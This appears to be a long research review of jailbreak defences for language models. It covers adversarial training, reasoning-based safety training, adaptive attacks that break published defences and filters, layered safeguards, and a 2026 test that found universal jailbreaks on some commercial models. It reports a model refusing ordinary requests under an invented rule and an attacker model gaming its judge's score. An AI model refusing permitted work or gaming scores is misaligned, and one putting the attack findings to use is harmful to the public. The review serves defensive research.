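| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
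| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame gave the most protection against readable rewordings of harmful requests, which its attacker had learned to write. Paulus and colleagues left unreadable strings out of the training because a perplexity filter can catch them, but the success rate of GCG, an attack that produces such strings, still fell by roughly half.

General knowledge scores hardly changed after training, but the effect on false refusals varied by test. The trained Llama model answered 69.9% of WildJailbreak's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, down from 98.8%, while its score on XSTest's harmless prompts rose from 84.4% to 88.0%. The trained Qwen model's scores fell by about six points on WildJailbreak and one point on XSTest.

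*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with training an attacker and a defender together. The attacker may settle on a few tricks that earn high rewards, and the defender may forget how to resist attacks that the attacker has stopped using. The paper's method sorts attacks by 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles, and gives the attacker a bonus for using neglected combinations. Earlier methods rewarded new wording, so an attacker could earn the reward by rephrasing the same trick.

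To prevent forgetting, DACE stores successful attacks and replays them. If a stored attack has succeeded s times and failed f times, its estimated chance of success is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

An attack with ten successes and no failures has an estimated success rate of 0.92. The software multiplies both counts by 0.9 each round, so if the attack isn't replayed for 20 rounds, the estimate falls to 0.69 and becomes much less certain. To choose an attack, the software draws a random value from each one's range of plausible success rates and picks the attack with the highest value. This method favours attacks known to be dangerous but sometimes rechecks uncertain ones. Yu and colleagues report that the model resists unfamiliar attacks better and keeps its general ability.

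Another version of the game, *CHASE* (2026), updates the attacker and defender in turn and gives neither access to the other's weights. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026) extends the game to agents that use tools over several steps.

### Will wider coverage be enough?

Researchers disagree about why adversarially trained models still fail. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that the training prompts are a poor sample of the language people use. Existing methods, they say, focus on finding the worst attack near each training prompt and neglect this sampling problem, so a model can resist an elaborate computed string and yet answer a simple rewording.

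To widen the coverage, they use a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. They give it the start of a harmful answer, and it generates prompts that could plausibly have come before. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, they generate 1,000 candidates and keep the 16 that work best on the model they are training. They then perturb the embeddings of those prompts as Xhonneux and colleagues did. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods, including latent adversarial training and circuit breakers.

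They also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in size, the average loss on real language differs from the average loss on the generated prompts by at most

2 × M × ε

where ε (unrelated to the limit on embedding changes) measures how far the generated prompts differ in distribution from real ones. Nobody can measure ε directly, because the true distribution of language is unknown. The bound also concerns an average over natural prompts, while an attacker looks for the worst prompt, however rarely anyone would write it. A model could have a very low average loss and still fail on a prompt that an attacker finds in twenty tries.

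Others doubt that training on known attacks can ever catch up with new ones. Zou and colleagues describe it as plugging particular holes, and Yu and colleagues say that training on pre-collected attacks protects a model only against the part of the threat already sampled. R2D2's failure against rewording supports this view, as does a result in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which examines small text classifiers on tasks such as spotting spam. After training on a weak attack that tries random tokens, no classifier met the target of holding GCG's success rate to 10%, even with larger models and more training.

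However, training on one type of attack has often protected models against other types. Perturbing embeddings during training protected some models against rewording attacks, even though the training included no readable jailbreaks, and training on AdvGame's readable attacks gave some protection against GCG. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* also cites evidence that training on computed strings of one length can protect against much longer strings of the same kind.

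Two experiments test more directly whether the attacks need to keep changing. In one, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B either through self-play or on a fixed set of attacks, and included ordinary conversations in both cases. Self-play led to fewer harmful replies than the fixed attacks did on WildJailbreak (37.2% versus 50.5%) and on HarmBench's ready-made jailbreaks (6.4% versus 8.4%). It made no difference on a collection of role-play jailbreaks that users had shared online.

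Paulus and colleagues instead let the attacker write fresh prompts but stopped it from learning to write better ones. Attacks on WildJailbreak then succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the attacker kept learning. On HarmBench, the two rates were almost equal, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Using a judge that scored each reply separately, instead of one that compared replies, raised the HarmBench rate more, to 14.1%. Much of AdvGame's success therefore comes from better feedback to the defender rather than from an improving attacker.

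An attacker seems to produce more varied attacks when the defender is also improving. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic made up more than 30% when the attacker and defender trained together through self-play.

These results favour wider coverage over a fixed list, but they come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the test attacks were already well known when the researchers designed their defences. Multi-turn attacks, which spread a jailbreak over a conversation, are a harder test for a method trained on single prompts. Self-RedTeam cut the rewording attack's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B by 39%, from 30.5% to 18.5%, but a multi-turn attack's by only 9%, from 88% to 80%.

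## Does reasoning before answering make a model harder to jailbreak?

Adversarial training changes how a model responds to a prompt, but it doesn't give the model more time to process the prompt before answering. Qi and colleagues showed that the first few tokens of an ordinary chat model's reply largely determine whether it refuses. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first, and could use it to work out what the user wants from a disguised request.

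### Teaching a model the text of the policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its first reasoning models, the o-series, to use their reasoning time. Earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, used written rules only to produce or grade training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from the examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the rules themselves and trains it to reason about them before it answers.

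OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant part of its safety policy into the system prompt, gives the model requests that the policy covers, and records the answers and chains of thought, which refer to the policy. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the first model on the remaining examples, so that it learns to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, OpenAI trains the model with reinforcement learning, using the second model to score new answers against the policy. Nobody has to write or label example answers by hand.

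In OpenAI's main example, a user sends an encoded request for help with hiding from the police. The model, o1, decodes the request, identifies the encoding as a trick, reviews the policy on wrongdoing and refuses. Here the safety check can use all of the model's ability, which is the parity between safety and capability that Wei and colleagues had called for.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compares o1 and an early version, o1-preview, with GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers.

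| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, difficult harmful requests | 28.7% | 6.6% | 8% |
| Unsafe answers, toxic conversations | 5.5% | 2.9% | 2% |
| False refusals, XSTest | 7.6% | 2.4% | 6% |
| False refusals, OpenAI's standard set | 9% | 7% | 7% |

Unsafe answers and false refusals both fell, so the o1 models hadn't just become more cautious. OpenAI also reports large gains against four sets of known jailbreaks. The gains were clearest on StrongREJECT, where OpenAI scored each request using only the 10% of jailbreaks that were most effective against it. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, pointed out that people had designed these jailbreaks for models without such training, and that new ones aimed at the chain of thought might work better.

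Requests that combined text with an image were an exception. False refusals dropped from 52% to 4%, but unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%. A model that recalls a policy from memory can also get it wrong. In a check of about 102,000 replies, OpenAI found 91 in which o1 had withheld information because of a rule that didn't exist. In one, it refused to write a study plan for a university application on the grounds that this would be cheating.

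### Giving the same model more time

Comparing GPT-4o with o1 can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in too many other ways. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI kept the model fixed and changed only how much it reasoned. They used o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and didn't train either on the attacks.

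Many of their tests had an unambiguous rule. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked block of text, in which an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. The attacks included long prompts full of misleading examples, an automated attacker that learned from its failures, and computed embeddings that only someone with the model's weights could insert. The attacks' success rates generally fell as the model spent more time reasoning, in many cases almost to zero. The same happened with instructions planted in web pages.

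The researchers applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests, and the models' safety scores rose almost steadily with reasoning time. They also tested an automated rewording attack, similar in structure to the one from *Twenty Queries*, that had up to 25 tries per request. But this attack consistently succeeded within a few tries, however long the model reasoned.

Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the judge and the policy. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, and OpenAI's policy often allowed the model to answer what was left. The judge compared the answer with the original request and counted it as harmful. This explanation is plausible, but an attacker still succeeds if the answer helps with the original purpose, whether or not the model broke a rule.

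More reasoning can't fix a gap in the policy. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely: it must separate instructions from other text, a policy must settle the case, the model must know that policy, and it must be able to apply it to prompts unlike those in its training. They claim that reasoning time helps only with the last of these.

The researchers also had 40 red-teamers attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The red-teamers continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

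| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

Each level had only 20 successes, too few to distinguish the average number of attempts at the three middle levels. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the gap between the lowest and highest levels would be about twice its standard error. The benefit is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Even at the highest level, a skilled person needed only about 23 attempts, so extra reasoning made attacks longer but did not rule out short ones.

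### Training the content of the answer

OpenAI's next method, safe completions, deals with requests whose wording hides the user's purpose. Such requests are a problem for a model trained to either comply or refuse, because it has to judge the user's intent. For example, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave the reasoning model o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. It refused the blunt version and fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise.

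The problem is worst for dual-use requests, such as many questions in biology and computer security, where the answer has both harmless and harmful uses. A general answer may be useful to a student and of little help to an attacker, while a detailed one could be dangerous whoever asks. With only two options, the developer must either turn away the student or risk giving the attacker the details.

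Safe completion keeps the fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment but teaches three kinds of response. The model can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative. In reinforcement learning, one score s measures how well the answer complies with the policy, and another, h, measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

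r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1, and a general explanation has h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.2 and 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. Helpfulness includes offering good alternatives, so the model can earn a reward even when it has to refuse.

OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity so that the model considers whether its answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user is seeking instructions for wrongdoing. The model should still refuse if the user states a clear intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

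To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in safety training, one with safe completion and the other with refusal training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the rest. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it matched the refusal-trained version's safety and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers, who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

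GPT-5's failures were also less serious than o3's. Of its unsafe answers to the biology prompts, 14.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point, partly because the scoring scale gives a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with safety advice 2. The prompts also came from ordinary use, not from attackers trying to defeat this training. The results support judging the answer instead of the user's apparent intent, but they don't measure how many tries a determined attacker would need.

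### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can run with or without reasoning, which allows a more direct comparison. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models. Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate 44.83 percentage points lower when reasoning was on. Cisco ran an average of about 466 such attacks per model, so chance can't explain a difference that large. But this is one model, tested by a company that sells AI security products, and Conley and Chang say their comparisons are not causal. The two settings may differ in ways that only xAI knows about.

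Independent tests on open models mostly suggest that reasoning makes them easier to jailbreak. *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, a 2025 paper on "self-jailbreak" in reasoning models, tested Qwen3 models on 2,000 harmful queries from WildJailbreak. Reasoning raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14-billion version and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32-billion version. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), turning reasoning on lowered the safety score of the 8-billion Qwen3 from 75.6% to 52.0% and that of Pangu, another small model, from 99.8% to 75.0%.

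A fuller study, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026), also measured false refusals. It sampled 32 replies to each prompt with reasoning on and 32 with it off, using four open models. Depending on the model and the type of prompt, the majority outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, three models became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests with reasoning on, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became less willing to answer either, so no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

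Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome was largely predictable before the visible reasoning began. A probe on the activations at the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would refuse with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They then cut each chain of thought short and generated eight answers from that point. If a share q of the answers were refusals, they scored the disagreement as

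4 × q × (1 − q)

which is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. After only a fifth of the reasoning, the average was below 0.2, roughly what one would get if 19 answers in 20 went the same way. The text often seemed to weigh both sides, but about 74% of these apparent changes of mind came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

An early decision can still be correct, since many prompts are easy to classify. The models were also fairly small, with at most about 20 billion parameters. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model uses its chain of thought to reconsider whether to comply.

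Tests that vary the amount of reasoning, rather than switching it on or off, have also produced conflicting results. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that small open models became more robust when software made them reason for longer. Ri and colleagues forced their models to keep reasoning past the point where they would normally stop, and found no gain in robustness.

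Reasoning may also do little to help a separate safeguard. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), Gemini, Claude and GPT models were all worse at detecting attack prompts when reasoning was on, some slightly and others clearly, though the researchers allowed only a little reasoning. Na's guard model also lost no accuracy without its reasoning.

### How reasoning can be misled

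A chain of thought gives an attacker something new to influence, and each step may bring the model closer to justifying compliance. Zaremba and colleagues found that an attacker could sometimes make a model reason less or spend its reasoning on something irrelevant. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical ones. A provider can watch for unusually short or long reasoning, because its length is easy to measure.

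Wu and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models less robust if the intermediate steps were exposed. This is a reason for providers to hide the full chain of thought from users and check it for harmful content, as Timm and colleagues recommend.

### Reasoning, policy text or training?

Most of the gain seems to come from the training, with reasoning helping the model apply what it has learned. Switching reasoning on did not help the open models, which suggests that reasoning is not enough by itself. In Yuan and colleagues' controlled comparison, both versions could reason, and changing what the training rewarded still made a difference. In the full paper on deliberative alignment, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) also tested the training stages separately. They found that fine-tuning gave the model a strong tendency to reason about safety, and that reinforcement learning refined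 it.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesizes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, which could explain the conflicting results. In its experiments, reasoning consistently added more protection to models that were already robust, and differences in model size didn't account for this. If so, developers would get more protection from reasoning by doing some adversarial training first.

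A model can learn to copy another model's style of reasoning and still keep some of its old unsafe behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found this in six small models fine-tuned on policy-based reasoning written by stronger ones. When they sampled eight replies per request, many requests that had first produced an unsafe reply got a safe one more than half the time. Unsafe replies also had activations closer to those of the original model than safe replies did. Choosing the reply whose activations were least like the original model's cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, but it lowered scores on maths and general knowledge tests by about 8% and 11%.

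The evidence that the policy text itself helps is weakest, because OpenAI introduced it together with a new way of training. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) found that learning from varied example cases generalised better than relying on a fixed list of rules, and reduced both harmful answers and false refusals. The choice of examples also matters in Kim, Tajwar and colleagues' *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which trains models to reason about harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts together so that they can't do well through a shortcut such as refusing everything.

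## Do defences hold when testers adapt to them?

Most of the results so far come from static tests, which use attacks made without regard to the defence. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it, as a real attacker might after failing a few times. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, defines an adaptive attack as one built after the developers have fully specified the defence. If they then change the defence, testers need to adapt the attack to the new version.

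Running a well-known attack directly against a defended model is a partly adaptive test, because the attack can respond to the defence's refusals but nobody has redesigned it. Even this can change the result a good deal, as it did in Ji and colleagues' tests of paraphrasing.

### Why testers assume a knowledgeable attacker

The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security testers still make this assumption. It is fair even to a provider that keeps its filters secret, because attackers can learn about a filter by seeing which prompts it blocks, and one person who works it out can tell everyone else. Many defences are also public. Knowing the design doesn't require access to the weights, so an attacker who can only send prompts can still adapt to the defence.

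Researchers working on image classifiers learned the value of adaptive tests after many defences failed. According to *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), later analysis showed that more than thirty peer-reviewed defences against altered images didn't work. Almost no new defences were tested adaptively in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, retested 13 defences from leading conferences and substantially weakened all of them, most to the level of an undefended classifier. Nearly all the original papers had included adaptive tests, but the researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. The successful attacks were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. The defences' developers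 who replied all accepted the results.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on every one they selected. Their attackers also had the classifiers' weights, which a prompt-only attacker lacks. The lesson about testing methods still carries over, because a test described as adaptive can be weak if the testers don't try hard enough to break that particular defence.

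### *The Attacker Moves Second*

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations applied the same approach to language models, retesting 12 published defences (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). Most of the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but most of the new rates were above 90%.

Only two of the 12 defences were mainly meant to stop jailbreaks. One, called RPO, extends the prompt with text optimised to make models refuse known attacks. Two automated adaptive attacks succeeded against it on 98% and 96% of requests. The other, circuit breakers, is a training method developed by Zou and colleagues. In their own tests, average attack success rates were below 10%, but the adaptive attack reached 100%.

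RPO was weak even without adaptive testing. In the static tests of *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, it cut the success of five attacks by only 2.2% on average and lowered answer quality by 16.3%. Circuit breakers are more worrying because they had done well against nine different attacks.

The other ten defences were meant to counter prompt injection. They included four filters that try to detect planted instructions. Nasr and colleagues tested these on an agent that handles email, travel and office tasks, first with a fixed attack and then with an automated search of up to 800 queries per task.

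| Filter | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |

A static test can reveal little about a filter. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter, so any filter would have scored perfectly. PIGuard resisted the search best, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of ordinary tasks with it, down from 74%.

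These figures may exaggerate how easily filters would fail against jailbreaks. Planted instructions can be hard for a filter to detect because the resulting action may be as ordinary as sending an email, whereas a jailbreak has to produce a harmful answer, which an output classifier can check for.

Tests of MELON, one of the remaining defences, give a rough estimate of how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. On a Llama 3.3 model, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full details.

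### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence, all involving prompt injection. At least one participant succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%.

The comparison favours the people, because it counts a success if any of them succeeded, while the search had only one run at each combination. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. A skilled person and a good automated search seem roughly comparable, but a large group of people finds attacks that a single search misses. This is a reason to value exercises such as Anthropic's red-teaming of its Constitutional Classifiers, where many people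 could keep changing their approach.

The paper draws four lessons for anyone who tests a defence:

- **Small static tests mislead.** Developers often design a defence around known attacks, and good results on similar attacks say little about new ones. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero scores on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.
- **Automated attacks are useful but not enough.** They can show that a defence fails. If they don't break it, a better attack still might.
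- **Human red-teaming still works.** The researchers want companies to tell their red-teamers how the defences work, and academics to spend time attacking their own proposals by hand.
- **Automated judges are unreliable.** In one experiment, the attacking model learned to raise its score without achieving anything useful. The researchers therefore checked successful attacks by hand.

### Can a broken defence still be useful?

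Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take, so they assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. Some of their attacks also used information the public wouldn't normally get. The search against the four filters used each filter's confidence score, and the attacks on RPO and circuit breakers used the model's token probabilities. The 98% and 100% success rates therefore don't measure how often someone with only a chat box would succeed in twenty tries.

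A defence that eventually fails may still slow attackers down. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful search took 13 queries with no filter and 46 with PIGuard. The extra queries give a provider that also monitors accounts more chances to detect the attacker. If a monitor flags each hostile prompt with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, the chance of at least three flags is 13% after 13 prompts and 85% after 46.

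Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, rather than aim for perfect robustness. They propose measuring the computation an attack uses. If a model has N parameters and processes L tokens, one pass takes about

2 × N × L

arithmetic operations. They add this up over the target model, the judge and any model that writes the attacks, and record how much computation it takes to succeed on half the requests.

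Counting the operations an attack uses can separate models that have similar success rates. Given ten tries per request, the rewording attack from *Twenty Queries* succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 97% to the largest. Reaching a 50% success rate took 15.5 trillion operations on the smallest and 38.9 trillion on the largest. But the total includes the target model's own operations, so a larger model can look harder to attack even if the attack takes no more tries. An attacker using a commercial service would pay the provider's price instead of running the target model.

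The attack was also quick to run. 200 requests took at most an hour on one graphics processor, or about 18 seconds each, so doubling the time would not deter attackers.

An attacker can also switch to whichever working attack takes the least computation, so a defence adds to the attacker's work only as far as it raises that minimum. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training. With the training, the rewording attack needed 43% more computation to succeed on half the requests, but a set of well-known jailbreaks, which needed less to begin with, took only 16% more. The training also raised the success rate of the token-level attack GCG from 36% to 67%.

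### When do layers help?

If no single defence is reliable, a provider can use several, but the benefit depends on how often they fail on the same prompts. If two filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same prompts, the share that both miss is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With p₁ and p₂ both at 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ. The filters together miss 1% only if their errors are independent (ρ = 0). They miss 5.5% if ρ is 0.5 and 10% if it is 1.

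Two filters can make correlated errors even if they have nothing in common, because some attacks are harder to spot than others. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks, of which 100 are well disguised. Each filter misses 55 of those and 45 of the other 900, or 10% overall. Even if the filters' errors are independent within each group, both will miss about 30 of the disguised attacks and two of the rest. That is 3.2% of the total, about three times the 1% predicted by multiplying the two overall miss rates. An attacker who has learned to send only well-disguised prompts will get past both filters about 30% of the time.

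*CASCADE* measured the benefit of layering defences under controlled conditions. It covered 19 attacks and 15 defences, and gave attacks of the same type equal numbers of queries, from 5 to 80 per request. It then tested combinations of defences against five of the strongest attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of successful attacks that still worked with each defence in place. The "if independent" column gives the product of the two defences' separate figures.

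| Combination | First alone | Second alone | If independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompt filters: PromptGuard and a 20-billion-parameter guard | 46.0% | 29.9% | 13.8% | 17.7% |
| Two prompt filters: PromptGuard and WildGuard | 46.0% | 20.1% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Two output filters: Llama Guard and WildGuard | 33.0% | 29.2% | 9.6% | 16.3% |
| The first pair of prompt filters, then the output filters | 17.7% | 16.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |

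Every combination did better than any of its parts alone, but let through 1.3 to 1.9 times as many attacks as it would if its parts failed independently. This comparison is approximate because the figures are averages over several attacks and two models. Adding reminders or other text to the prompt helped much less. The best such combination cut attack success by 30.5% and lowered answer quality by 13.9%.

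The defences also worked on newer models. A three-stage combination stopped every attack that had worked on GPT-5.4 mini and 96.3% of those that had worked on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It also refused about 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, none of which the models had refused without it. A lighter pair of prompt filters stopped 90.4% and 84.8% of the attacks, respectively, and refused only 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

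But the researchers acknowledge that they chose these attacks for their success on undefended models, so the results don't show how well the layers would hold up against someone who had studied them. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that a standard attack never got past their best layered system on clearly harmful requests, while an attack designed for that system succeeded on 71% of them.

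In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) examined how much each layer contributes when the attacker knows about it. They put seven defences around Vicuna and attacked them separately and together. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 74% of requests. A guard model cut this to 3%, but none of the other six defences got it below 65%.

Combining those six reduced the success rate to 57%. The expected rate based on the separate tests was 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed individually. The researchers also attacked four pairs of the six, and no pair did better than its stronger member. Adding all six to the guard model changed the success rate from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while false refusals on a set of harmless prompts rose from 26% to 83%. The full system refused 23 of the 100 harmless prompts that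 every defence had allowed when tested alone.

Even the guard model's 3% depended on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with an attack in which a language model rewords the request. This attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the original attack, yet it succeeded on 19% of requests with the guard and 22% with no defence. The search against the guard had a head start from prompts found on the undefended model, so the guard probably helps more than this small gap suggests. Still, testing with only the original attack would have overstated how well the guard works.

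These experiments used two old, small models, and one of them, Llama 2, resisted attacks so well that many comparisons on it were uninformative. The experiments and *CASCADE* suggest that layering works when each layer already stops a good share of the attacks it will face, but can't make up for layers that an adaptive attacker has learned to avoid. Providers should therefore look for layers that fail on different prompts, as Anthropic's probe and text classifier seem to do.

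### A checklist for a credible test

- **State what the attacker can do.** Give the number of queries, the computing budget and the feedback allowed. A result obtained with confidence scores or token probabilities belongs in a different column from one obtained with text alone.
- **Finish the defence before the final attack.** If the developers change it afterwards, they should test it again with an attack adapted to the new version.
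- **Attack the undefended model with the same budget.** If the attack fails there too, the test can't show that the defence works.
- **Use several unlike attacks, including readable rewording.** *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, distinguishes attacks held back during development, which test whether a defence generalises, from new attacks adapted to the finished defence. A good test includes both.
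- **Let skilled people try.** Tell them how the defence works and give them an easy way to query it.
- **Attack the whole system.** Separate tests can show which layers do anything, but they don't predict how the assembled system will perform.
- **Publish success rates at several numbers of tries.** A defence that holds for twenty queries and fails at a thousand may be good enough for a service that bans accounts quickly.
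- **Report harmful answers and false refusals together,** for the same settings.
- **Read the replies that the judge marked as successful,** and a sample of those it didn't.
- **Describe a failed attack accurately.** "We found no jailbreak in 200,000 queries" is a result that others can check and try to beat. "The defence is robust" is not.

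## How well defended are the leading models of 2026?

Developers seldom publish results for the same jailbreaks on each other's models, so their figures can't be used to compare defences. To make that comparison for FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, Timm and colleagues tested flagship models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, in June and July 2026. They used each company's commercial interface, so a jailbreak had to get past any filters around the model as well as its safety training.

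### The same attacks on every model

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of them state a harmful aim openly. The other half ask for technical details that have little legitimate use, so they are harmful even without a stated aim. This avoids much of the ambiguity about intent that Zaremba and colleagues faced. Two outside specialists reviewed each technical request. They agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industry uses some of the same materials and procedures.

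The team collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums. They rewrote most of them because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known jailbreaks. The techniques combine in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. Each combination is a fixed prompt with a space for the harmful request, and some add a fixed follow-up message.

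Trying every combination with every request on four models would have taken over two million conversations, so the team filtered the combinations in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of the domain's full 72. The table counts the combinations that passed all three stages in at least one domain.

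| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-chosen combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if any exist |

On the two weaker models, the expert red-teamer's combinations worked far more often than random ones did. The success rate rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone picking at random from the red-teamer's list would need, on average, between one and two tries to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and about two for Gemini. Across the ten pairings of these two models with a domain, the red-teamer's combinations did best where the random ones also did best, so the red-teamer didn't discover new kinds of weakness.

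Even the weaker models had some strong defences. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons on any of the four. None of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in that domain either, whereas ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 was as easy to jailbreak as Grok 4.3 or easier, so newer models aren't necessarily better defended.

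### What zero in a thousand can show

If a share p of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none would be

(1 − p)^1,000

If 0.3% of combinations worked, a search of this size would have a 5% chance of finding none. So probably no more than about three combinations in a thousand work on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But that could still be 300,000 of the 100 million in the pool. If one in 10,000 worked, the pool would hold about 10,000 universal jailbreaks, and the search would miss them all nine times in ten. The 500 expert-chosen combinations are better evidence, given how well they did elsewhere, though they come from one person who didn't tailor them to either model.

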